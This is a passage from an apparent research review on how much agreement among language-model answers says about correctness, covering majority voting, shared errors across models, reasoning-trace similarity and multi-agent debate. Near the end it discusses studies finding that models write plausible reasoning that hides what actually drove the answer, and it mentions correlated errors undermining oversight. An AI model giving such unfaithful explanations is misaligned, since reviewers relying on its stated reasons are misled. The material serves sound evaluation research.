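| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
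| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, the index was higher with reasoning on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024, but the comparisons share models and are not fully independent. The size of each difference is much less certain, and four of the ten 95% intervals include zero.

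The two modes also fail on different problems, which could distort the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with reasoning on. Those 25 might be problems with an unusually tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the typical difference hardly changed.

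Ding's shuffling test showed that some agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options. Position can't explain the rise in agreement on the mathematics benchmarks, which have no options. That rise may be because reasoning lets a model catch arithmetic slips, which lead to scattered answers, but not misunderstandings, which lead to the same answer each time. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

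The answer format affected how often wrong answers matched at least as much as reasoning did. Two random guesses among the three wrong options of a GPQA question would match a third of the time, and two among nine wrong options would match a ninth of the time. Qwen3's wrong answers matched about 60% to 77% of the time on both multiple-choice benchmarks, so they were concentrated on a few options even when there were ten. On the AIME, they matched only 10% to 26% of the time.

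### Why voting lost so little

If reasoning makes errors match more often, voting should help reasoning models less. But on MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors both for four reasoning models and for four models without reasoning. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models already had about 96% of single answers right and so had fewer errors to fix.

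Matching errors matter mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are correct, because a correct answer with more than half the votes wins however the rest are split. Turning reasoning on reduced these from an average of 37% of problems to 14%. For the 8B model, they fell from 80% to 17% of problems on the AIME, but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA. Reasoning made errors harder to outvote but left far fewer problems where this mattered, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

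Althoubi also looked at problems where some samples, but fewer than half, were correct. The vote picked the correct answer on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. The lower rate for reasoning models fits the collision results, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

Giving more weight to confident samples did not help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes, using signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the reasoning trace and the number of hedging words. Testing each on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 tests. None showed a significant improvement over a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

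The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. If seven of eight samples share a wrong answer, the one correct sample needs more than seven times their average weight to win, and few confidence signals differ that much between samples. When the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Some signals also changed direction between modes. In a fitted combination of six signals for the 8B model, a higher probability on the answer counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

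### Errors repeated in every sample

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer to a question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. For each question a model got wrong with greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Because the answers were free text, they used a separate program to check whether the answers in each pair implied each other.

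They counted these errors for nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors, which may help explain why agreement among a larger model's answers is not always a better guide to its accuracy.

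Semantic entropy is a common way to detect errors from variation among answers. A program samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the samples, the entropy is

−Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

With base-2 logarithms, ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 1. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, which the method treats as the strongest sign that the answer is correct.

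Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models and two datasets. It separated right answers from wrong ones well when the errors varied between samples, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC can fall below chance because models' answers sometimes vary on questions they get right, so a self-consistent error can look more reliable than a typical correct answer.

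This failure is largely built into the test, since the researchers selected errors that don't vary and then tried to detect them by their variation. Other methods give more informative results. When Tan and colleagues used the probability a model gave to its answer being true, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for varying errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from the model's internal activations. The probes did better, but their AUROC was also lower for self-consistent errors (0.75 to 0.86) than for varying ones (0.86 to 0.96). Self-consistent errors seem to resemble correct answers in the model's activations as well as in its text.

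Adding a probe on a second model's activations as it processed the same answer raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model's activations evidently contained some information that the first model's lacked.

### How much a tempting answer explains

Even independent samples will often agree on a wrong answer if the model favors that answer strongly enough. If a model has a 70% chance of choosing a particular wrong option, about 35 of 50 independent samples will choose it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such preferences.

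They used batches of samples for the same question, such as the 50 that each student collected in Ding's study. They set aside a batch in which a wrong answer had won and used the other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated batches in which a wrong answer won. Dividing the average agreement rate in those batches by the rate in the real batches that a wrong answer won gives the share of agreement that the preferences explain. For example, if the average rate was 0.80 in the real batches and 0.72 in the simulated ones, the preferences would explain 90% of the agreement.

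For the GPT-4.1 models, preferences explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on the AIME. Zhang and colleagues then sampled five open models themselves, and preferences explained essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks. The estimates ranged from 100% to 106%, and a simulation showed that the excess came from estimating the preferences from few batches.

The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has a source of correlation that open models lack, because Ding's students each wrote their own prompt, while every open model received one fixed prompt. Suppose half the students' prompts led GPT-4.1 to answer "14" 90% of the time, and the other half led it to answer "16" just as often. Each batch would have an agreement rate of 0.9. Averaged over many batches, though, the model would seem split between the two answers, and batches simulated from that average would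 have an agreement rate of only about 0.5.

Two results give this explanation some support. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary from batch to batch, their simulation produced more agreement than the real AIME data had. The lowest figure on each benchmark also came from GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step instructions, which had nearly seven batches per question to average over, compared with about two or three for the others. They did not test GPT-4.1 with a single fixed prompt, which would settle the question.

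A stable preference for certain wrong answers is enough to explain wrong majorities, at least in the open models. The cause of this preference is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether it comes from the model's training. Tan and colleagues suggest that it comes from common misconceptions in the training data, but they did not test this.

### Different models, same mistakes

Asking a second model is a natural response to a model that repeats its own errors. How much it helps depends on the two error rates and on how correlated the errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

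*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two independent models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept a given false claim 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 3.7%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models share mistakes. They compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

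Models from the same company shared more mistakes on both leaderboards, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after accounting for company and, where known, design.

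Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% and they would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

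Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend probably owes little to accurate models failing only on the hardest questions, where models may all choose the same wrong option. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two good models that both give the true answer when the key is wrong would count as sharing a mistake. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models released since.

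*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so two models that forecast near 50% on every question would err in the same direction each time, even if their forecasts were unrelated.

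Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results mostly because the two studies counted different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama got right. Tan and colleagues also required Llama to repeat the error in every sample, and free-text answers can differ in many more ways than multiple-choice ones. A second model can therefore catch many of the first model's errors and still tend to choose the same wrong option when it fails.

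Choosing the second model from another family had little effect on how often both models accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using probes on their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A less accurate second model can cancel out the benefit of more independent errors, so it makes sense to check its accuracy before considering its family.

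Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the dataset, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It missed cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent.

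### Five voting rules on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether a cleverer way of counting could get around shared errors. They asked five open models yes-or-no or true-or-false questions from four sources: general knowledge, common sense, expert-level problems and forecasts of events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times, for 125 votes in all. The researchers compared a plain majority vote with four other rules:

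- taking the most confident answer
- weighting votes by stated confidence
- weighting votes by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- choosing the answer that was more popular than the models had predicted.

The last rule, called "surprisingly popular", can work when a few voters know the truth and also know that most people don't. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes. They expect 95% of voters to agree with them, while the 20% who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect 80% to say yes. On average, voters predict that only 8% will say no. Because 20% do, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly chooses it.

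None of the five rules was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the general knowledge questions, for example, a plain majority vote raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 74% to 80% but left the larger gpt-oss-120b at 80%. With 100 questions per source, and only 35 for the expert-level problems, the margins of error were around 10 points or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

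The forecasting result provides little evidence about shared errors because the models' single answers were right about half the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, voting between two options can't improve on that accuracy, even if every vote is independent.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong votes always match and the collision index is always 1. In this respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. Their study shows that, for open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, voting is unreliable when wrong answers can't differ. It doesn't show what happens with open-ended questions or with the strongest closed models.

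They also tested models on questions with no correct answer. They showed the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models still made similar choices, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. A shared tendency to pick B would not produce this score, because the correction accounts for how often each model picks each letter. The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in the string.

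Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models agree partly because of built-in tendencies, not just because they learned the same facts. The test supports this conclusion for meaningless questions. It is unclear how much these tendencies contribute to shared mistakes on real questions, because real questions give models much more information to use.

### When voting helps in mathematics

Voting works well in mathematics, which seems hard to reconcile with all this. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute its success to the availability of verifiers, such as programs that can check a solution and throw out wrong ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' original majority vote used no verifier and still raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on grade-school math problems by almost 18 percentage points.

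The collision index suggests a better one. If two wrong samples for a question match with probability *I*, the most common wrong answer can make up at most √*I* of the wrong samples. The correct answer is therefore sure to win a large enough vote if its share of all samples is above

√*I* / (1 + √*I*)

When the index is 0.14, the average for the 8B Qwen3 model on the AIME with reasoning off, a correct answer needs at most 27% of the samples to win the vote. When the index is 0.65, the model's average on GPQA, a correct answer could need up to 45%. So voting can succeed with a smaller share of correct samples on open-ended problems, provided that the model finds the correct answer reasonably often.

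Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found much the same across different models. Four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each answered every question once. On MATH-500, all four gave the same answer to 85% of the problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. On two years of AIME problems, every unanimous answer was right, though the set had only 60 problems. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

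Liu's model of shared errors shows why models often agree on a wrong answer when it is tempting. Suppose four models are all wrong, and each has the same chance of giving one particular wrong answer. If that chance is 50%, all four will give that answer one time in 16. If it is 90%, they will do so about two times in three. On GPQA, Liu traced some unanimous errors to tendencies that all four models shared, such as giving a chemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

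Models don't always share fewer wrong answers in mathematics than in other subjects. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and 4.0% of the harder problems in OlympiadBench, compared with 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The number of options can't explain why the rate is higher on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA, because MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and GPQA has four.

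There is also reason to be cautious about Liu's GPQA results. The four-model vote scored 36.9%, the same score that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B got with 64 votes in Bahuguna's test. A score this low for these models suggests a problem with how they were run, so the share of GPQA errors they have in common may not reflect their normal performance.

A majority vote was more accurate when the answers came from different models than when more samples came from one model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a vote with one answer from each of the four models was 70% accurate, compared with 43% for 32 samples from Qwen3-235B alone. Some of that difference could be because the other models were better at the problems. When Liu matched the accuracy of the individual answers, using different models still raised majority accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or four or five problems.

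Even so, the models' errors were far from independent. Their average correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. Liu found this when some models were much stronger than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored below the best single model. A user with an answer key for similar questions can find the strongest model and may do better to rely on it. Without a key, the user may not know which model is strongest, and a vote avoids relying entirely on a weak one.

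## What agreement between reasoning traces shows

A majority vote counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. In Wang and colleagues' bike-trip problem, two traces reached the correct answer by different calculations, but a vote would have counted them the same as two copies of one calculation. Some researchers would trust the answer more because different calculations led to it, while others would worry about a model that gives a new reason each time. Testing either idea requires a way to measure how similar two traces are.

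### Four ways to compare traces

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The method takes little compute, but it misses small differences that can make a calculation wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 32 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME and compared pairs of traces that ended in different answers. Of 403 such pairs, 76% had a similarity above 0.95. On one geometry problem, a trace with the correct answer, 504, had a similarity of at least 0.997 to traces that ended in 48 and 424.

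An entailment classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran one on each pair of neighbouring sentences in a trace and scored the trace's coherence as the share of pairs without a contradiction. This score misses contradictions between sentences that aren't neighbours, and any one-sentence trace gets a perfect score. A trace can also be consistent but based on a false premise. Of the seven models tested, Microsoft's small Phi-2 had the highest coherence score, 0.86, and the lowest accuracy, 43%.

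A judge model reads whole traces and answers a question about them, such as whether two traces make the same mistake. It can follow an argument across paragraphs, but other information in the prompt can bias its answer. In Pathak, Chen and colleagues' *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of traces after seeing the correct answer, so it may have favored traces that reached it. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 78% of the time, but being within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale.

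The fourth method breaks the traces into steps and merges them into one graph. In Parulekar, Lee and colleagues' *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a language model lists the steps in each trace and the earlier steps that each step relies on. An embedding model groups similar steps from different traces, and the language model then separates any that make different claims. The finished graph shows how many traces state each step.

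The quality of the graph depends on how accurately steps are merged. When Parulekar and colleagues skipped the language model's check, the accuracy of the answers they chose with the graph fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Embeddings alone had merged steps with similar wording but different claims, such as the same calculation with different numbers. Even with the check, human raters agreed that the steps matched in only 83% of the merged pairs they reviewed. The method can also miss steps that do match. On one logic question, seven traces concluded that the answer was uncertain, but their wording differed so much that the method merged only three of the conclusions.

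### Why different routes might be stronger evidence

The case for different routes is that they are less likely to go wrong together. Suppose two traces each have a 60% chance of reaching the right answer to a four-option question. Their errors are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong options. Both traces are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both choose the same wrong option with probability 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 3 = 0.053. If their answers match, the shared answer is right with probability

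0.36 / (0.36 + 0.053) = 0.87

If the second trace is a copy of the first, the answers always match, and the match adds no information. The shared answer is still only 60% likely to be right. Other assumptions give results in between:

| How the two traces are related | Chance that the answers match | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, errors spread over three options | 41% | 87% |
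| Independent, all errors on one option | 52% | 69% |
| Second trace copies the first half the time, otherwise as in the first row | 71% | 68% |
| Second trace always copies the first | 100% | 60% |

Different reasoning routes help in this calculation only if they make the errors more independent or more scattered. Two traces can use different algebra and still misread the question in the same way. Sampling traces separately doesn't guarantee independence either, as the steady model in the earlier ten-question example showed.

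The opposing view is that a model with a good reason for its answer should keep finding that reason, so scattered reasons suggest a poorly grounded answer. Parulekar and colleagues build this view into their scoring. A fact taken from the question gets a weight equal to the share of traces that state it. For any later step, the weight is

(share of traces that state the step) × (average weight of the steps it relies on)

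If different traces reach a step from different premises, the formula uses the set of premises with the highest average. For example, a step that appears in 8 of 12 traces and whose best premises average 0.5 has a weight of 0.33. The method chooses the answer with the highest weight. If two answers have equal votes, it favours the one whose traces share more of their reasoning.

Parulekar and colleagues also count agreement between different routes as evidence for an answer, although their formula adds nothing for a second route. In their example, a GPQA question about a quantum measurement, nine of 12 traces correctly answered that the probability was 1/3. Four of the nine squared an inner product, and four divided one squared length by another.

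### Reasons that differ and reasons that exclude each other

Both views can be right because they apply to different cases. The two quantum calculations differ, but both are valid. Other pairs of reasons contradict each other, so at most one can be true.

A problem from the 2026 AIME shows how traces with incompatible reasons can still agree. The task is to find the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Six of 32 traces from Qwen3-8B gave the answer 0. Liu and colleagues report that these traces included only one radius, either 9 or 41, and also counted its negative, so the two values cancelled out. A vote would count a trace that treats 9 as the only size as agreeing with one that treats 41 as the only size, although they contradict each other and both are wrong.

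Traces that give incompatible reasons for the same answer can't all be sound. If ten traces give the same answer, with five relying on one reason and five on another that is incompatible with it, the agreement rate is 1 but at most half the traces have a true reason. The probabilities of the two reasons also can't add up to more than 100%, so the reasons can't both be 60% likely to be true.

An answer may still be right when the traces behind it conflict. Suppose one trace concludes that Ann can get out of a contract because she never signed it, and another concludes that she can because she was a child when she signed it. At most one of these reasons is true, but either would be enough to get her out of the contract. The conflict matters more if she has to explain her position to a court.

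Counting the steps that two reasoning traces share doesn't show whether the traces are compatible. Two valid calculations can have few steps in common, and so can two incompatible readings of a contract. A person, a classifier or a judge model has to check whether the steps of one trace contradict those of the other.

### How much reasoning the traces share

Parulekar and colleagues measured overlap on 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, short stories and logic. Four small open models from different developers each produced three traces per question. For each chosen answer, the researchers followed the best-supported steps back through the graph to get one line of reasoning, then randomly picked another line to the same answer. The median overlap between the two lines was 29% of their combined steps.

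That figure means the graphs usually held more than one justification for an answer. It doesn't measure how similar two typical traces are, because each line can combine steps from several traces and the second line had to differ from the first. In a comparison of individual correct traces, those from the same model shared 36.9% of their steps, while those from different models shared 28.5%. Sampling one model repeatedly therefore gives somewhat less varied reasoning than sampling several models, though most steps still differ.

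The steps that more traces stated were slightly better. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the best-supported line with the random one without being told which was which. It preferred the best-supported line 57% of the time, or 61% after adjusting for length, where 50% would mean no preference.

Using shared steps to choose the answer made little difference to accuracy. Over three runs of every question, the graph method scored 69.4% and a plain majority vote scored 69.0%. The graph method was right and the vote wrong in 110 cases, and the reverse was true in 91. Most of the benefit came from tied votes, where the graph method chose correctly 49% of the time and a random tie-break did so 41% of the time. When all 12 traces came from one model, the graph method had a clearer advantage, with 101 wins and 72 losses across the four models.

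A more direct test of the dispute is whether traces with the correct answer share more steps than traces with a wrong one. On questions where the graph and the vote were both right or both wrong, traces with the correct answer shared only 0.8 percentage points more of their steps than traces with the leading wrong answer. The gap was 8.4 points where the graph corrected the vote, but a gap in that direction is expected there because the graph favours answers with more shared steps.

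Some correct answers also have more possible justifications than others. Correct traces shared about 35% of their steps on tax law questions, where they tended to apply the same rules, but only 18% to 26% on questions about stories. On the logic benchmark, the graph did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain". It corrected the vote's answer in one such case and made it wrong in nine, perhaps because there are many ways to argue that a conclusion doesn't follow. Low overlap in such cases would be a poor reason to distrust the answer.

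The collision index measures how often wrong answers match, but not whether they result from the same mistake. To check this, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 traces for each problem in six mathematics competitions and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether pairs of wrong traces failed because of the same basic error. On 94% of the 127 problems they could use, Gemini found a shared error more often in pairs with the same wrong answer than in pairs with different wrong answers.

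This doesn't mean that 94% of matching wrong answers came from the same error, because a problem counted towards that figure even if the rates for the two kinds of pair were, say, 40% and 30%. The judge also read whole traces, so it could probably see whether the final answers matched, which may have influenced its decision.

The result gives some support to the case for different routes. If traces with the same wrong answer tend to make the same mistake, an answer supported by several unrelated arguments is less likely to be wrong. But this helps in practice only if correct traces are noticeably more varied than wrong ones, and Parulekar and colleagues' 0.8-point gap suggests they aren't.

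### Stable answers and similar traces

Şenol and colleagues scored the stability of answers and traces separately. They asked seven models 975 questions three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Answer consistency was the share of answer pairs that matched. Trace stability was the average BERTScore between the replies. BERTScore uses embeddings to match each word or part of a word in one text with the most similar one in the other.

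Every model scored higher on trace stability than on answer consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.91 on stability and 0.78 on consistency, and Phi-2 scored 0.82 and 0.49. Şenol and colleagues take this to mean that the content of the reasoning is more stable than the answer, but the two scales aren't comparable. BERTScore without rescaling tends to be high for any two English texts on the same subject, while the consistency score can fall to 0.

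Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with answer consistency and 0.57 with trace stability. Whether a model's answers matched each other was therefore a better guide to its accuracy than whether its traces had similar wording.

Part of the 0.93 may come from replies that contained no readable answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B had an answer consistency of 0.287, which Şenol and colleagues attribute to the model changing its answer. But at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, so the score can't fall below 0.33 if every reply contains a readable answer. Some replies must have had no answer the software could read. It marked those wrong, which would lower both accuracy and consistency.

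### Whether a trace supports its own answer

Before comparing traces, a researcher can check whether each one leads to the answer that follows it. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the answer, added "The final answer is" after the question and finished reasoning, and let the model complete the sentence. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones.

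If 60% of a model's traces were correct, those rates would make an answer 84% likely to be right if it stayed the same on the repeat and 20% likely if it changed. The 84% is close to the 87% for two independent traces, and the repeat needs only a few extra words from the model instead of a second full trace.

But the rates vary widely between benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, Qwen3-8B was right on 31% of questions and repeated its answer on 67%. Even if it repeated every correct answer, it also repeated at least 53% of the wrong ones, so a match would be much weaker evidence that an answer is right on Minerva.

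Yu and colleagues also tested how much the repeated answer depended on the trace. They combined the match and the probability of the new answer into a score, then measured how well the score ranked right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.83 with the original trace, 0.73 with the question alone and 0.68 with an unrelated trace. The reasoning therefore added information, but the score could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones without it.

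The full method also uses the probabilities of the words in the trace. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, slightly better than the 0.88 from the agreement rate among eight samples, but it had the advantage of training on answers already marked right or wrong, which a vote doesn't need. The check is most useful when every sample agrees. In those cases, 243 of 7,485 answers were wrong, and the vote gave them the same score as the correct ones. Asking again can still separate some of the wrong answers from the correct ones. Results outside mathematics were mixed.

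Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, used a judge instead of asking the same model. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. After removing the final answer and translating the trace into English, they asked Llama 4 Scout which option the reasoning supported. These are the ranges across the six models for how often the trace failed to support the model's answer:

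| Language | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Hindi | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

In every language, answers that the trace did not support were more likely to be wrong. But the trace supported most wrong answers, including at least 87% of each model's wrong answers in English, so checking for this support would have missed most errors. Yu and colleagues found a much higher failure rate for wrong answers, possibly because they used open-ended mathematics, or because solving a problem again differs from reading which option an argument favours.

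Ovalle and colleagues conclude that traces are less reliable in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Their figures support this for wrong answers, but when the answer was right, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian had rates close to those for English, and only Korean stood out. A translation problem specific to Korean could explain that, and the researchers checked translations only from Spanish. The judge was also one of the six models tested and chose the same option as human raters on only 15 of 24 traces, so differences of one or two percentage points deserve little trust.

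A trace can support its answer and still be badly written or argued. Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models and had the judge rate the most confident 10% of each model's traces. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the least likely words in a trace. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both had 63.6% accuracy, but their reasoning scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100, respectively.

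High accuracy among the confident traces didn't guarantee good reasoning scores either. Across six benchmarks, 79% of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces were correct, compared with 77% of the DeepSeek model's, but Phi-4-Reasoning had a reasoning score of 69.7 and the DeepSeek model had 88.5. Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's traces contained a short, correct solution followed by repetitive text. The repetition made the model look more confident, because repeated words are easy to predict, but lowered the judge's ratings. A low reasoning score can therefore come from poor writing after a sound solution as well as from faulty logic.

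### Whether the trace reflects the computation

All of these methods compare texts, so they can't establish whether the steps in a trace are the ones that led the model to its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Pathak and colleagues also call one of their judge's ratings "faithfulness", but they use it to mean that the text is consistent with itself.

There are good reasons to doubt that traces are always faithful. Earlier studies reviewed by Şenol and colleagues, including those by Lanham and colleagues and by Turpin and colleagues (both 2023), found that models can write plausible explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. Ding's shuffling test suggests how this might happen. An option's position affected which answer the models chose, but a trace might defend that choice with a scientific argument and never mention position. Even if fifty samples all repeated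 that argument, their agreement wouldn't reveal the effect of position.

Giving the model its own trace and asking again doesn't show whether the reasoning in the trace produced the original answer. Yu and colleagues' comparison with unrelated traces shows that the text affects the repeated answer. But if a model had chosen an answer first and then written a convincing argument for it, reading that argument again would lead to the same answer. A better test is to change something that might have caused the answer, such as the order of the options, and see whether the answer changes without that factor appearing in the stated reasons.

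Faithfulness matters more when the answer depends on weighing evidence, as in choosing between two job applicants, than when a reader can check the argument directly. A reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But a trace can give acceptable reasons for choosing either applicant, so a reader who finds no fault in them still won't know whether something else decided the outcome.

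## What debate does to agreement and to accuracy

When a model answers a question several times separately, it can't use one answer to correct another. In a debate, agents read each other's answers before they vote. One agent's sound argument might expose another's mistake, but a persuasive wrong argument might also spread.

Du and colleagues introduced the standard debate procedure in 2023. As Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) describe it in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, several agents first answer a question independently. Each agent then reads the others' replies and either keeps its answer or changes it. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the latest answers determines the final answer. The agents are often copies of one model. With three agents and three rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round, the procedure takes nine calls to the model. Du and colleagues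 reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies with debate than with single answers.

"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. In the design that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, models argue for competing answers in front of a judge, who may be unable to find or check the answer alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this adversarial debate from cooperative debate, which ends in a vote. Adversarial debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict, whether or not the debaters agree. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that it worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but their results on other tasks were mixed. Only cooperative debate produces the agreement that someone might take as a sign of a correct answer.

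### A vote before and after the discussion

A debate produces several answers instead of one, and it lets the agents respond to each other. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these effects by comparing a vote over five agents' first answers with a vote after they had debated. The agents were copies of one small model, tested on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two sets) and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds. In some debates every agent read every reply, in others each agent read only some, and in the rest a central agent combined the replies.

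| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Best of nine debate settings | 74% | 70% |
| Vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

When all the Qwen agents read each other's replies, average accuracy fell from 74% with two rounds of debate to about 70% with five, which is lower than a single agent's accuracy.

Qwen's average depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, though. On its 100 questions, the vote scored 99%, while the debate setting that was best overall scored 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, both average about 73%. Llama's vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded.

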